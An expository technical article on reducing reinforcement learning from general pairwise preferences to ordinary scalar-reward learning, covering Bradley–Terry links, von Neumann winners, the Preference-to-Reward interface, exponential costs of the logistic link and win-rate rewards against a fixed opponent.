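# Reducing learning from general preferences to scalar-reward reinforcement learning and adversarial games

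## Preferences, rewards and what a reduction has to preserve

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that studies how a system can learn to act by trial and error. The system takes actions, its surroundings respond, and a number called the reward records how well things went. Most of the theory assumes the reward is given, but for many tasks, such as writing a good summary or a considerate reply, nobody has a formula for it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that people recognise good behaviour far more easily than they specify it. Developers of language models therefore ask evaluators to pick the better of two outputs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the family of methods that learn from such choices.

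A comparison carries less information than a pair of rewards. The two rewards determine which output should win, but a single comparison doesn't show how large the difference is. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, asked whether this makes learning from preferences harder. They answered mostly with reductions, which turn a preference problem into one with numerical rewards and pass it to an existing algorithm. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) describes everyday RLHF practice as a reduction too, in which developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and then train the system against that model. Whether this works depends first on the structure of the preferences.

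### Policies, trajectories and comparisons

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. In the simplest setting, a language model receives a prompt and produces a response. If the whole response counts as one action, the policy π is the model's probability distribution over responses, and the episode ends after one step.

Other tasks, such as a robot carrying a cup across a room, take many steps. At each of H steps, the robot is in some state (where it stands, how full the cup is), chooses an action, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the current state and action. This is a Markov decision process (MDP), and the full record of states and actions is a trajectory. Where rewards exist, the value of a policy is the total reward it collects on average. The policy only partly controls the trajectory because the transitions are random, a complication that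 does not arise for one-step responses.

Evaluators compare pairs of outputs, y and y′, which are responses or trajectories depending on the setting. The preference function M(y, y′) is the probability that an evaluator prefers y to y′. It satisfies M(y, y′) + M(y′, y) = 1, so M(y, y) = 1/2. For two policies π and π′, M(π, π′) is the average of M(y, y′) when y is drawn from π and y′ from π′.

Preferences are utility-based if a hidden reward r produces them through a link function σ:

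M(y, y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)).

The link function turns a difference in reward into a probability. The probability increases with the difference and is one half when the difference is zero. The usual choice is the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which gives the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, a response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred in 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 2 is preferred in 88%. Because the probability depends only on the difference, adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change it. Preference data can therefore determine a reward only up to a constant for each prompt, as Chen, Chi and colleagues note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

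A general preference model has no hidden reward, and M can be any table of probabilities that obeys the sum rule. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys dueling bandits, which are learners that pick two options at a time and observe only which one wins. It lists several assumptions that fall between utility-based and general preferences. Strong stochastic transitivity, for example, requires that if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c by a margin at least as large as either of those. All utility-based preferences meet this condition. A much less demanding assumption is that a Condorcet winner exists, meaning one option that beats every other in direct comparison.

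### Three responses in a circle

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with M(A, B) = 0.8, M(B, C) = 0.7 and M(C, A) = 0.6. Each entry below is the probability that the response on the left wins.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

No reward can fit this table. With any link function, M(A, B) above one half requires r(A) > r(B). The other two probabilities require r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A), and no three numbers satisfy all three inequalities. The misfit is also large, since a Bradley–Terry model that matches the first two comparisons exactly predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, compared with 40% in the table. The table also has no Condorcet winner.

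A population's preferences can form a circle like this even when every member's preferences are transitive, as Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues point out in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015). If a third of evaluators rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. Anyone with a consistent ranking agrees with at most two of these three preferences, so the three probabilities in the table above could total at most 2 if every evaluator were consistent. They total 2.1, so some evaluators must have circular preferences themselves. Experiments by the psychologist Amos Tversky in 1969, which Wang and colleagues cite, found that people sometimes do.

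It is less clear how common such cycles are. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, report that most real political electorates have a Condorcet winner. They also quote simulations with 15 voters in which the probability of a Condorcet winner fell from 98% with three alternatives to 59% with fifty. Dudík and colleagues, however, cite work in which dueling-bandit problems without a Condorcet winner arise regularly in practice. A language model chooses among far more than fifty responses, so elections provide only limited evidence that cycles are rare in preferences over its responses.

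### The von Neumann winner

If every response loses to some other, what should a learner aim for? Dudík and colleagues proposed to let the policy randomise. A von Neumann winner is a policy, usually a randomised one, that no other policy beats with probability above one half. In the running example it plays A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 1/2. The check takes three lines:

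- against A: 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.2 + 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.5
- against B: 1/3 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.3 = 0.5
- against C: 1/3 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 0.7 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.5

An opponent who mixes the responses does no better, because its result is an average of these three.

It is also the only such policy. Suppose a policy chooses A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. To avoid losing on average, it needs c ≥ 3b against A, 3a ≥ 2c against B, and 2b ≥ a against C. Together these give c ≥ 3b ≥ 1.5a ≥ c, so all three conditions must hold with equality. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that any cycle of three responses has a unique solution, which gives each response a positive probability.

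C gets half of the probability although its only victory is the narrowest of the three. Each response is weighted in proportion to the margin between the other two. A beats B by a wide margin, so the policy must play C often to stop an opponent from always answering with A.

A von Neumann winner exists whenever the number of options is finite. The proof uses a game in which two players each choose a policy, and each wants their own output to win. Let v be the highest probability of winning that the first player can guarantee. The game is symmetric, so the second player can also guarantee v, which limits the first player to at most 1 − v. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the guarantee and the limit are equal, so v = 1 − v and v is one half. The winner is a symmetric Nash equilibrium, meaning that if both players use it, neither can gain by switching. For tasks with context or many steps,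 the same argument applies to a very large table with one row and one column for each deterministic policy.

Social choice theorists call this idea the maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras described in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984. Brandl and colleagues show that it randomises only when there is no Condorcet winner, an alternative that beats every other in a majority vote. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) gives the example of 900 voters in three equal groups, where the first alternative beats each of the others by two to one. The maximal lottery then puts all of its probability on that alternative. Brandl and colleagues also prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule, among those that may randomise, that satisfies two consistency requirements. A lottery that two separate electorates both accept must remain acceptable when they merge, and adding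 variants of one alternative must leave the chances of the rest unchanged. For language models, *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes maximal lotteries as a replacement for standard RLHF and shows that a family of existing training methods already approximates them.

Brandl and colleagues concede that deciding a presidential election by lottery would be highly controversial, and find lotteries better suited to small choices that recur often. A model that answers similar prompts many times a day is closer to the second case. Even so, the guarantee holds only on average over the policy's random draws, and each response it might produce loses to some other response.

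Learning algorithms find the winner only approximately, so they need a measure of distance from it. The standard one is the duality gap. For a pair of policies π₁ and π₂ it is

max over π of M(π, π₂) − min over π of M(π₁, π),

which is the total that the two players could gain by deviating. It is zero exactly at equilibrium. If both players use the same policy, the gap is twice the winning probability of the strongest reply, minus one.

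| Policy | Strongest reply | Policy's chance against it | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| always A | C | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| always B | A | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| always C | B | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| each with probability 1/3 | A | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) | none beats it | 0.50 | 0 |

If a learner must always give the same response, its best choice is A, which has a worst-case win rate of 40%. Randomising correctly between responses raises this to 50%. Wang and colleagues call a policy an ε-approximate von Neumann winner if its gap is at most ε, which means that no opponent beats it with probability above 1/2 + ε/2.

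### Four questions to ask of a reduction

*Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015) describes a learning reduction as a procedure that transforms examples of a complex problem into examples of a simpler one, runs a learning algorithm on those, and transforms the predictions back. Its standard example is sorting items into k classes by training k yes-or-no predictors, one for each class, which can go wrong even when the training succeeds perfectly.

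An item might belong to class 1 with probability 46% and to classes 2 and 3 with probability 27% each. No class reaches one half, so the most accurate yes-or-no predictor answers "no" for all three, and the procedure has to guess. It is wrong 67% of the time, whereas always naming class 1 would be wrong 54% of the time. The first question for any reduction is therefore whether a perfect solution of the simpler problem gives a perfect solution of the original. Beygelzimer and colleagues call a reduction with this property consistent. They fix the procedure in this example by having the predictors estimate probabilities instead of answering yes or no.

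A similar problem can arise in preference learning, even when the learner knows the true reward. According to Wang and colleagues, the von Neumann winner coincides with the reward-maximising policy if preferences are utility-based and the environment is deterministic, but the two can differ when outcomes are random. Suppose a cautious policy always earns a reward of 1, while a gamble earns 4 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher average reward, 1.2, but under the Bradley–Terry model evaluators prefer the cautious policy's trajectory about 53% of the time. If these are the only two policies, the cautious policy is the von Neumann winner even though the gamble maximises expected reward.

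No learner solves its problem perfectly, so we also need to know how its errors carry over to the original problem. With the yes-or-no predictors, an average error rate of ε can grow to (k − 1)ε in the final classification. In the repaired version, the bound on the final error grows with the square root of the predictors' error, so halving the bound requires cutting their error to a quarter. Errors can also add up in multi-step tasks. If a reward estimate is off by e at each of H steps, it may misjudge the whole trajectory by as much as H × e.

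The third question is how much interaction and human feedback the reduction requires, which Wang and colleagues measure separately. Sample complexity counts the learner's interactions with the environment, and query complexity counts the comparisons it requests from people. The distinction matters because a simulated robot can run a million episodes overnight, far more than a team of evaluators could judge in that time. The most obvious reduction, in which the learner requests a comparison at every episode, adds nothing to the sample complexity but may still require more comparisons than people can provide.

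Finally, a reduction may need particular comparisons as well as enough of them. A theorem may guarantee a good policy from N comparisons only if they involve the right outputs. A learner that chooses its own comparisons can work towards meeting that condition, but one that is given a fixed dataset cannot.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In online learning, the system gathers data during training, so it can try actions it knows little about and correct itself. In offline learning, it has to choose a policy using only a fixed dataset that other policies produced. Both occur in RLHF, where developers may collect new comparisons during training or use an existing set.

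In offline learning, the natural rule of picking the action that looks best in the data can fail. Chen and colleagues give an example with two actions, whose average rewards are 1 and 0. Each observation has noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the dataset contains N − 1 observations of action 1 but only one of action 2. When N is large, the learner knows the value of action 1 almost exactly. But the single observation of action 2 exceeds 1 about 16% of the time, and the learner then picks the wrong action. More observations of action 1 do not help, and Chen and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays above 0.075 for every N. An online learner would try action 2 again and soon discover that it is worse.

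The remedy is pessimism, which means choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable model still consistent with the data. In this example, the learner subtracts a penalty from each action's observed average and picks the action with the highest result. For an action with n observations, the penalty is √(2 log(4K/δ)/n), where K is the number of actions and δ is the tolerated chance of failure. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.1 for action 1 and 3.2 for action 2. The single observation of action 2 would now have to exceed about 4 to mislead the learner, which happens in roughly one in 45,000 datasets.

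With high probability, each action's true average lies within its penalty of the observed average. The chosen action's true average is then at least its lower bound. That bound is at least as high as the best action's lower bound, which is at most two penalties below the best action's true average. The loss is therefore at most twice the best action's penalty, however poorly the data cover the other actions.

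This is why pessimism needs only single-policy coverage, which means that the dataset covers what one target policy does. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) defines its coefficient C as the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the target policy visits a pair to how often the pair appears in the data. With one state and a target policy that always takes the best action, C is one divided by that action's share of the data, so it is 1 if the dataset contains only that action and 10 if the action makes up a tenth of it. The loss of the pessimistic rule shrinks in proportion to √(C/N), up to a logarithmic factor, so a dataset with C = 10 has to be about ten times as large as one with C = 1 to achieve the same loss. Earlier analyses commonly required the dataset to cover every policy, which few real datasets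 do.

Rashidinejad and colleagues show that even if the best action is missing from the data, the pessimistic rule does nearly as well as any action that the data cover properly. They also found that when the best action makes up more than half of the data, copying the most frequent action has an error that falls exponentially with N, far faster than the guarantee for pessimism. But copying fails completely once that share drops below one half, and no single setting of the penalty is optimal in both situations.

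All of this assumes that an action's value doesn't depend on what anyone else does. In a preference game, the value of a response depends on the response it is compared with. The corresponding condition is unilateral coverage, a more demanding condition which requires the dataset to cover every pairing of an equilibrium policy with an arbitrary opponent.

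## Recovering a reward by comparing with a fixed trajectory

If a hidden reward generates the preferences, the natural plan is to recover that reward and pass it to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Wang and colleagues do this with the Preference-to-Reward interface, which sits between the evaluators and a standard algorithm, the host. The host runs a policy, submits the resulting trajectory and receives a numerical reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The interface produces that number from comparisons and is designed to use as few of them as possible.

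### How the interface works

Before training starts, the interface runs a random policy once and stores the trajectory, τ₀, which becomes the baseline for every later comparison. Evaluators only ever see trajectories that the system really produced, because they may find artificial ones hard to judge. The interface also needs a set of candidate reward functions, and it assumes that the true reward r* is one of them. When the host submits a trajectory τ, the interface proceeds as follows:

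1. If τ has come up before, return the same label as last time.
2. Otherwise, calculate r(τ) − r(τ₀) for every reward function still in the candidate set. If the highest and lowest results differ by less than a tolerance 2ε₀, return any one of them.
3. If they differ by more, ask evaluators to compare τ with τ₀ m times, and record the fraction of comparisons that τ wins.
4. Invert the link function. The label is the number x between −H and H for which σ(x) comes closest to that fraction.
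5. Drop the reward functions that fit badly, meaning those whose squared errors on all the labels from evaluators add up to more than ε₀²/4. Then return the label.

With the logistic link, step 4 takes the logarithm of the odds. If τ wins 73 of 100 comparisons with τ₀, its label is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The label estimates r*(τ) − r*(τ₀), which differs from the true reward r*(τ) only by a constant, so it is enough to find the best policy.

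The interface saves human effort in step 2. Suppose a robot's reward is an unknown weight times the water it delivers, minus another unknown weight times the minutes it takes. The baseline delivers half a cup in 10 minutes. Evaluators prefer a full cup in 10 minutes 88% of the time, which gives a label of 2, so a whole cup is worth 4. They prefer half a cup in 5 minutes 73% of the time, which gives a label of 1, so each minute lowers the reward by 0.2. The interface can then calculate, without asking anyone, that three-quarters of a cup in 8 minutes should get a label of 1 + 0.4 = 1.4.

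This relies on the true reward being among the candidates. With circular preferences like those among A, B and C, no reward fits, and the labels depend on which response serves as the baseline. The procedure also treats the m answers about a pair as independent, which is doubtful if one person gives them all. In an extension, evaluators rank K trajectories at once. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, this can cut the number of queries by a factor of about K. But the reduction comes from ranking many copies of the same two trajectories, and Wang and colleagues think a person is unlikely to rank each pair of copies independently.

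### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose the host alone needs C episodes to find a policy within ε of the best. Wang and colleagues prove that with the interface it still needs only C episodes, and that the number of comparisons is at most about

d² / (α² g(ε)²),

up to logarithmic factors. Here α is the smallest slope of the link function over all reward differences between −H and H, and g(ε) is the largest error in the rewards that the host can tolerate. The remaining quantity, d, is the eluder dimension of the candidate rewards, which measures how many trajectories evaluators may have to judge before the rest become predictable. For rewards that are linear in a list of features, it is roughly the number of features.

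The proof first bounds the number of trajectories sent to evaluators. A trajectory τ is sent only when two surviving reward functions disagree about it by more than 2ε₀. At least one of them must then be wrong about τ by more than ε₀, even though it fits all the earlier answers. The eluder dimension d is the length of the longest sequence of trajectories in which such an error is possible at every step, so evaluators judge at most d trajectories.

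The other factor is m, the number of comparisons for each of those trajectories. Step 5 must not rule out the true reward, and errors from up to d labels add up there, so each label must be accurate to about ε₀/√d. With m comparisons, the observed fraction is typically within about 1/√m of the true probability, and inverting the link can magnify that error by 1/α. This makes m proportional to d/(α²ε₀²). Multiplying by d trajectories and setting ε₀ to half of g(ε) gives the theorem.

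The constants are loose. When reward differences can reach 2, the inequality in the proof requires about 134,000 comparisons to estimate one label to within 0.1 of its true value with 95% confidence, while the usual normal approximation gives fewer than 4,000. The theorem is therefore more useful for estimating how the number of comparisons grows than for deciding how many evaluators to hire.

Wang and colleagues work out the figures for tabular MDPs, which have few enough states and actions to list in a table. Evaluators compare single state-action pairs, and d is about |S||A|, the number of states times the number of actions. With UCBVI-BF, a standard tabular algorithm, as the host, the bounds are about

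- H³|S||A|/ε² episodes, and
- H²|S|²|A|²/(α²ε²) comparisons.

Doubling the number of states doubles the episodes and quadruples the comparisons. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the bound on comparisons is 5/α² times the bound on episodes. For the logistic link, whose slope never exceeds 1/4, this ratio is at least 80. The number of comparisons can therefore exceed the number of episodes the host runs, even though it does not grow with that number. Part of this excess comes from the generality of the proof. In the tabular case, evaluators could judge each state-action pair to the accuracy the host needs, which would remove one factor of |S||A|.

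One alternative is to ask evaluators about every trajectory, but this overloads them and halts training while they answer. Another is to learn the whole reward function first, as OpenAI did for its language model InstructGPT in 2022. But without a good existing dataset, developers must then collect trajectories that cover whatever the host might later try, an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning. The interface leaves exploration to the host and needs evaluators on at most d occasions.

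### Why the host must tolerate errors

Most reinforcement learning algorithms can handle noisy rewards because the noise averages out over repeated visits. Errors in the interface's labels don't average out, since the same trajectory always gets the same label. The theorem therefore requires a host that is g(ε)-robust, meaning it still finds a policy within ε of the best when every trajectory's reward is off by up to g(ε).

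For tabular algorithms, a short argument shows this. If the reward at each of H steps is off by at most ε/(4H), the value of any policy changes by at most ε/4. If the host finds a policy within ε/2 of the best on the incorrect rewards, that policy is within ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/4 = ε of the best on the true ones. Aiming for ε/2 instead of ε means UCBVI-BF needs four times as many episodes, so the interface increases the sample complexity by only a constant factor.

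The argument works because a tabular algorithm accepts any table of numbers as a reward. An algorithm for larger problems may assume that rewards are linear in known features, and rewards with errors may not be. Wang and colleagues say that many linear algorithms tolerate small errors anyway, and they give a conversion that works for any host algorithm. It replaces each reward r with a coin flip that pays 2H with probability 1/2 + r/(4H) and −2H otherwise, so the average payment is still r. A small error in r then changes the coin's odds only slightly. If the error is at most 1/C, no sequence of payments over C episodes becomes more than e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as it would be without the error, so the chance of failure grows by less than a factor of three.

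This conversion creates a lot of work for the evaluators. It sets g(ε) to 1/C, so the bound on comparisons becomes d²C²/α², which grows with the square of the host's number of episodes. The interface's main advantage is that human effort doesn't depend on the host's sample complexity, but this holds only for hosts whose robustness is better than 1/C.

### Building comparisons into the algorithm

The interface treats the host as a black box, so it can't use anything the host has learned about which trajectories matter. Wang and colleagues also modify one algorithm, optimistic maximum likelihood estimation (OMLE), to produce P-OMLE. It keeps a set of reward functions and transition models that plausibly explain the data. In each round, it finds the combination of policy, reward function and transition model with the largest predicted advantage over τ₀, runs that policy, and requests one comparison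 between the new trajectory and τ₀. It then discards the reward functions that make the comparison results so far much less likely than the best-fitting one does, and filters the transition models in the same way.

P-OMLE never inverts the link, so a single answer is useful to it and it doesn't need m repetitions. When OMLE runs through the interface, the bound on comparisons grows with d³. For P-OMLE it is about

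H² d ln|R| / (α²ε²)

plus a term for learning the transitions, where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. The improvement from d³ to d is somewhat flattering, because for linear rewards ln|R| itself grows with the number of features. P-OMLE also requests a comparison in every round, so evaluators have more to do when the environment is hard to learn, even if the reward is simple. In such an environment the black-box interface may need fewer comparisons.

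In some one-step problems, the bound doesn't depend on d. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) considers Bradley–Terry preferences and an objective that penalises moving away from a reference policy. Its bound on regret, the total shortfall against the best policy, doesn't involve the eluder dimension and grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The bound does contain a factor exponential in a regularisation parameter, but the same factor appears when the learner observes numerical rewards, so it doesn't come from using comparisons.

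### When the link is unknown or flat

Both methods assume that the link function is known and that its slope stays above zero. Wang and colleagues show with two small examples that both assumptions are necessary.

In the example for an unknown link, a task can end in one of three states, with M(s₁, s₂) = 0.7, M(s₂, s₃) = 0.8 and M(s₁, s₃) = 0.903. The logistic link explains these probabilities with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A link made of straight lines explains them equally well. For positive differences it is

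σ₂(x) = 0.5 + x up to x = 0.3, and 0.8 + 0.516(x − 0.3) beyond that,

with σ₂(−x) = 1 − σ₂(x). The rewards are then 0.2, 0 and −0.3. The difference between s₁ and s₃ is 0.5, for example, and σ₂(0.5) = 0.8 + 0.516 × 0.2 = 0.903.

The learner has two actions. Action b always leads to s₂, while action a leads to s₁ with probability 0.61 and to s₃ with probability 0.39.

| Link | Average reward of a | Average reward of b | Better action |
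|---|---|---|---|
| logistic | 0.61 × 0.847 − 0.39 × 1.386 = −0.024 | 0 | b |
| straight lines | 0.61 × 0.2 − 0.39 × 0.3 = +0.005 | 0 | a |

Even a learner that knows every transition and preference probability exactly can't tell which action is better. The published proof has the two probabilities of action a reversed, with 0.39 for s₁ and 0.61 for s₃. With those numbers, a is worth −0.515 under the logistic link and −0.105 under the other, so b is better under both links and the example doesn't prove the lemma. Using 0.61 for s₁ and 0.39 for s₃ fixes the example, although the better action under each link is then the opposite of the one named in the proof.

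The links lead to different choices only if a reaches s₁ with a probability between 0.600 and 0.621, and even then the wrong choice is only slightly worse. The disagreement also requires random outcomes. If every action had a certain outcome, the learner could choose the outcome that beats the others without knowing by how much. The von Neumann winner doesn't require a link either, because it depends only on the preference probabilities. Here a beats b with probability 0.61 × 0.7 + 0.39 × 0.2 = 0.505, so a is the winner whichever link is correct.

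*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) lets evaluators compare two batches of trajectories by their average reward, which can avoid the lemma's limitation. In the example, evaluators could compare a batch containing s₁ and s₃ with a batch containing s₂ twice. The mixed batch would win 43.3% of the time under the logistic link and 45% under the other link, a difference that a few thousand comparisons would reveal.

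Zhang and Ying avoid identifying the link. Their algorithm makes a small random change to the policy, takes a majority vote on whether batches from the new policy are better, and moves towards or away from the change accordingly. They prove that it approaches a stationary policy, which small changes no longer improve but which may not be the best overall. Larger batches make the vote more reliable, but they acknowledge that people may not be able to judge the average quality of a large batch accurately.

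The example for a flat link uses evaluators who never make mistakes. They choose the better trajectory however small its advantage, so the link jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else. They prefer s₁ to s₂ and s₂ to s₃. Action a now leads to s₁ or s₃ with equal probability, and action b again leads to s₂. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 for s₁, s₂ and s₃ fit these preferences perfectly, and action b is better because the average reward for action a is −0.25. Rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5 fit just as well, but the average for action a is then +0.25, so action a is better.

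In this case the learner knows the link but still can't choose, because perfectly consistent answers reveal only the order of the outcomes. The learner has to infer the size of a difference from how often evaluators disagree about which outcome is better, so the interface depends on some noise in their judgments.

### The exponential cost of the logistic link

The logistic link lies between these cases. Its slope is never zero, but it is at most 1/4 and falls to about e^(−x) when the reward difference x is large.

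| Largest reward difference | Win probability | Slope α | 1/α² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 26 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 91 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 485 million |

If each of H steps earns a reward between 0 and 1, two trajectories can differ by as much as H, and the bound on comparisons grows in proportion to e^(2H). A sharper analysis could replace 1/α² with roughly 1/α, because the answers vary little when one side nearly always wins. The remaining comparisons are actually needed as long as the baseline stays the same. At a difference of 10, the baseline wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and until it has won a few times, nobody can tell a difference of 10 from one of 12. Since τ₀ comes from a random policy, a host that improves steadily will reach differences this large. Wang and colleagues conjectured that a local measure of the slope could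 replace the global minimum and reduce the number of comparisons.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the exponential dependence on the reward range, R_max, in one-step problems by changing the comparator during training. Its algorithm, SE-POPO, first trains a policy to win as often as possible against the initial model. This policy may still be far from the best one, but its reward is higher than the initial model's by at least a constant amount. It becomes the comparator for the next round, and after about R_max rounds the comparator is good enough for win probabilities to be informative again.

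The proof depends on an inequality that translates win probabilities back into rewards. If a response y is at most 1 better than the comparator y′, its shortfall from the best response y* satisfies

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20 R_max × (M(y*, y′) − M(y, y′)).

The factor on the right is now proportional to R_max instead of exponential in it. The total number of comparisons grows with R_max⁷/ε², a power so high that the guarantee requires fewer comparisons only when the range is large. Leaving aside all other factors, R_max⁷ is 10 million for a range of 10, compared with 485 million in the table. For a range of 5, it is 78,000, compared with 23,000.

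An experiment with the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3 illustrates the problem with weak comparators. Chen and colleagues trained one version on comparisons between its own responses and another on comparisons with the initial model's responses, using a separate reward model in place of human evaluators. After two rounds, both versions beat the initial model 87% of the time, but the first had an average reward of −3.35 and the second −4.09, a clear difference that was barely reflected in the win rate. The practical benefit of SE-POPO was modest, with a win rate of 73.3% on held-out prompts, compared with 72.4% for a standard method without deliberate exploration.

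*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives a lower bound which suggests that a fixed comparator is the obstacle. The example has three responses, with rewards of 0, R_max − 2 and R_max, and a reference model that almost always gives the worst one. Both good responses beat the reference model's response nearly every time, so the comparisons hardly distinguish them. With probability at least 1/64, a learner that uses this comparator remains measurably worse than the best policy for a number of rounds that can be exponential in R_max. The result concerns a particular family of exploration algorithms, but the Preference-to-Reward interface has the same shortage of information.

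Comparing two responses from the current policy can also fail. In another of Li and Yan's examples, an existing algorithm keeps producing two poor responses because there is still uncertainty about how they compare with a third, which is the best. It then compares the two poor responses with each other, which doesn't resolve that uncertainty. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. The regret of their method over T rounds grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference policy, and depends only polynomially on R_max. This is √T without the penalty and T^(2/3) when β is 1. Earlier methods achieved √T with the penalty, but their regret depends exponentially on R_max. Li and Yan conjecture that avoiding this exponential dependence requires a slower rate.

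The way an algorithm explores can also bring back the exponential dependence on the size of reward differences. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measures success by win probability, as Chen and colleagues do, but directs exploration towards pairs whose difference in reward is uncertain. The width of that uncertainty includes a factor of one over the slope, and this factor can be as large as 4e^S when reward differences reach S. The implementation replaces the theoretical width with one scaled to past data.

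SE-POPO and Li and Yan's method have guarantees only for one-step problems, and Li and Yan's analysis also leaves out prompts. Wang and colleagues' conjecture is about tasks with many steps, where the range of rewards grows with the task's length.

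## Win probability against a fixed opponent as the reward

The Preference-to-Reward interface assumes that a hidden reward exists, and its labels depend on an arbitrary baseline when preferences run in a circle. A simpler reduction needs no hidden reward. It fixes an opponent policy μ and scores each output by how often it beats the outputs of μ. The win-rate reward of y is

r_μ(y) = M(y, μ) = the average of M(y, y′) over y′ drawn from μ.

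Any table of preference probabilities has such averages, so this reward exists for every preference function, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

### From comparisons to ordinary reinforcement learning

The learner can estimate this reward without calculating the average. In each episode, it runs its current policy to get y, runs μ separately to get y′, and asks an evaluator to choose between them. The learner receives 1 if y wins and 0 if y loses. For a given y, the probability of receiving 1 is the average of M(y, y′) over the opponent's draws, which is r_μ(y). The result of a single comparison is therefore an unbiased estimate of r_μ(y), with a standard deviation of at most one half.

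The value of a policy π under this reward is M(π, μ), its overall chance of beating μ. Because μ never changes, a given output has the same reward distribution in every episode, so the problem is ordinary single-player reinforcement learning with noisy rewards. In a task with many steps, the reward arrives at the end of the episode. If evaluators judge only the final state, a standard algorithm can treat the reward as earned by reaching that state. If they judge the whole trajectory, the algorithm must be able to learn from one number per episode.

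This reduction needs no link function, so the number of comparisons needed to estimate a reward no longer includes the factor 1/α². It also needs no special robustness, because each visit to an output brings a fresh comparison. However, it requires one comparison per episode, whereas the interface's human effort doesn't grow with the number of episodes. Developers can avoid asking a human in every episode by training a preference model on human comparisons and using its predictions as rewards, as Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) do in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. But the model's errors, like those in the interface's labels, don't average out.

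### The optimum is a best response

For one-step responses, the value of a policy is a weighted average:

M(π, μ) = Σ π(y) r_μ(y) ≤ max over y of r_μ(y).

The two sides are equal exactly when π puts all of its probability on responses with the highest reward. An optimal policy is therefore a best response to μ, meaning that no policy beats μ more often, and always giving the same highest-reward response is optimal. An optimal policy wins at least half of its comparisons with μ, since copying μ wins exactly half. In longer tasks, the same argument applies with deterministic policies in place of responses.

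Nothing in this argument concerns opponents other than μ. In the running example, the choice of opponent decides the outcome:

| Opponent μ | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform | 0.567 | 0.467 | 0.467 | A |
| always A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | C |
| always B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | A |
| always C | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | B |
| von Neumann winner | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | any |

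With a uniform opponent, the learner settles on A, although C beats A 60% of the time. A's high reward comes mostly from beating B 80% of the time. If the opponent always plays A, results against B no longer affect the reward, and the learner picks C.

More generally, A is the best response when the opponent plays B with probability above 1/6 and C with probability below 1/2. These thresholds are the von Neumann winner's probabilities for B and C. When μ is the von Neumann winner, all three responses earn the same reward, so every policy is optimal. With any other opponent, at least one response earns less than the best, so a policy that uses all three, as the von Neumann winner does, can't be optimal. No fixed opponent gives a reward whose only optimum is the von Neumann winner, so algorithms that aim for it have to change the opponent during training.

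### A uniform opponent and the Borda score

The reward against a uniform opponent is nearly the same as the Borda score, named after a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it on a ballot. Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues define the score in *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015) as the probability of beating another option chosen uniformly at random. Their definition leaves out comparisons of an option with itself, so the scores in the example are 0.6 for A and 0.45 for B and C. Multiplying these scores by 2/3 and adding 1/6 gives the rewards in the table, so the scores and rewards rank the options the same way.

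Comparing each option with a random rival turns a dueling bandit into an ordinary one. Finding the best option then takes a number of comparisons roughly equal to the sum of 1/gap² over the other options, where an option's gap is how far its Borda score falls below the best one. Jamieson and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the preference table, no algorithm can do much better. If the gaps are all large, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of options, whereas the best bounds they knew for finding a Condorcet winner grew at least quadratically.

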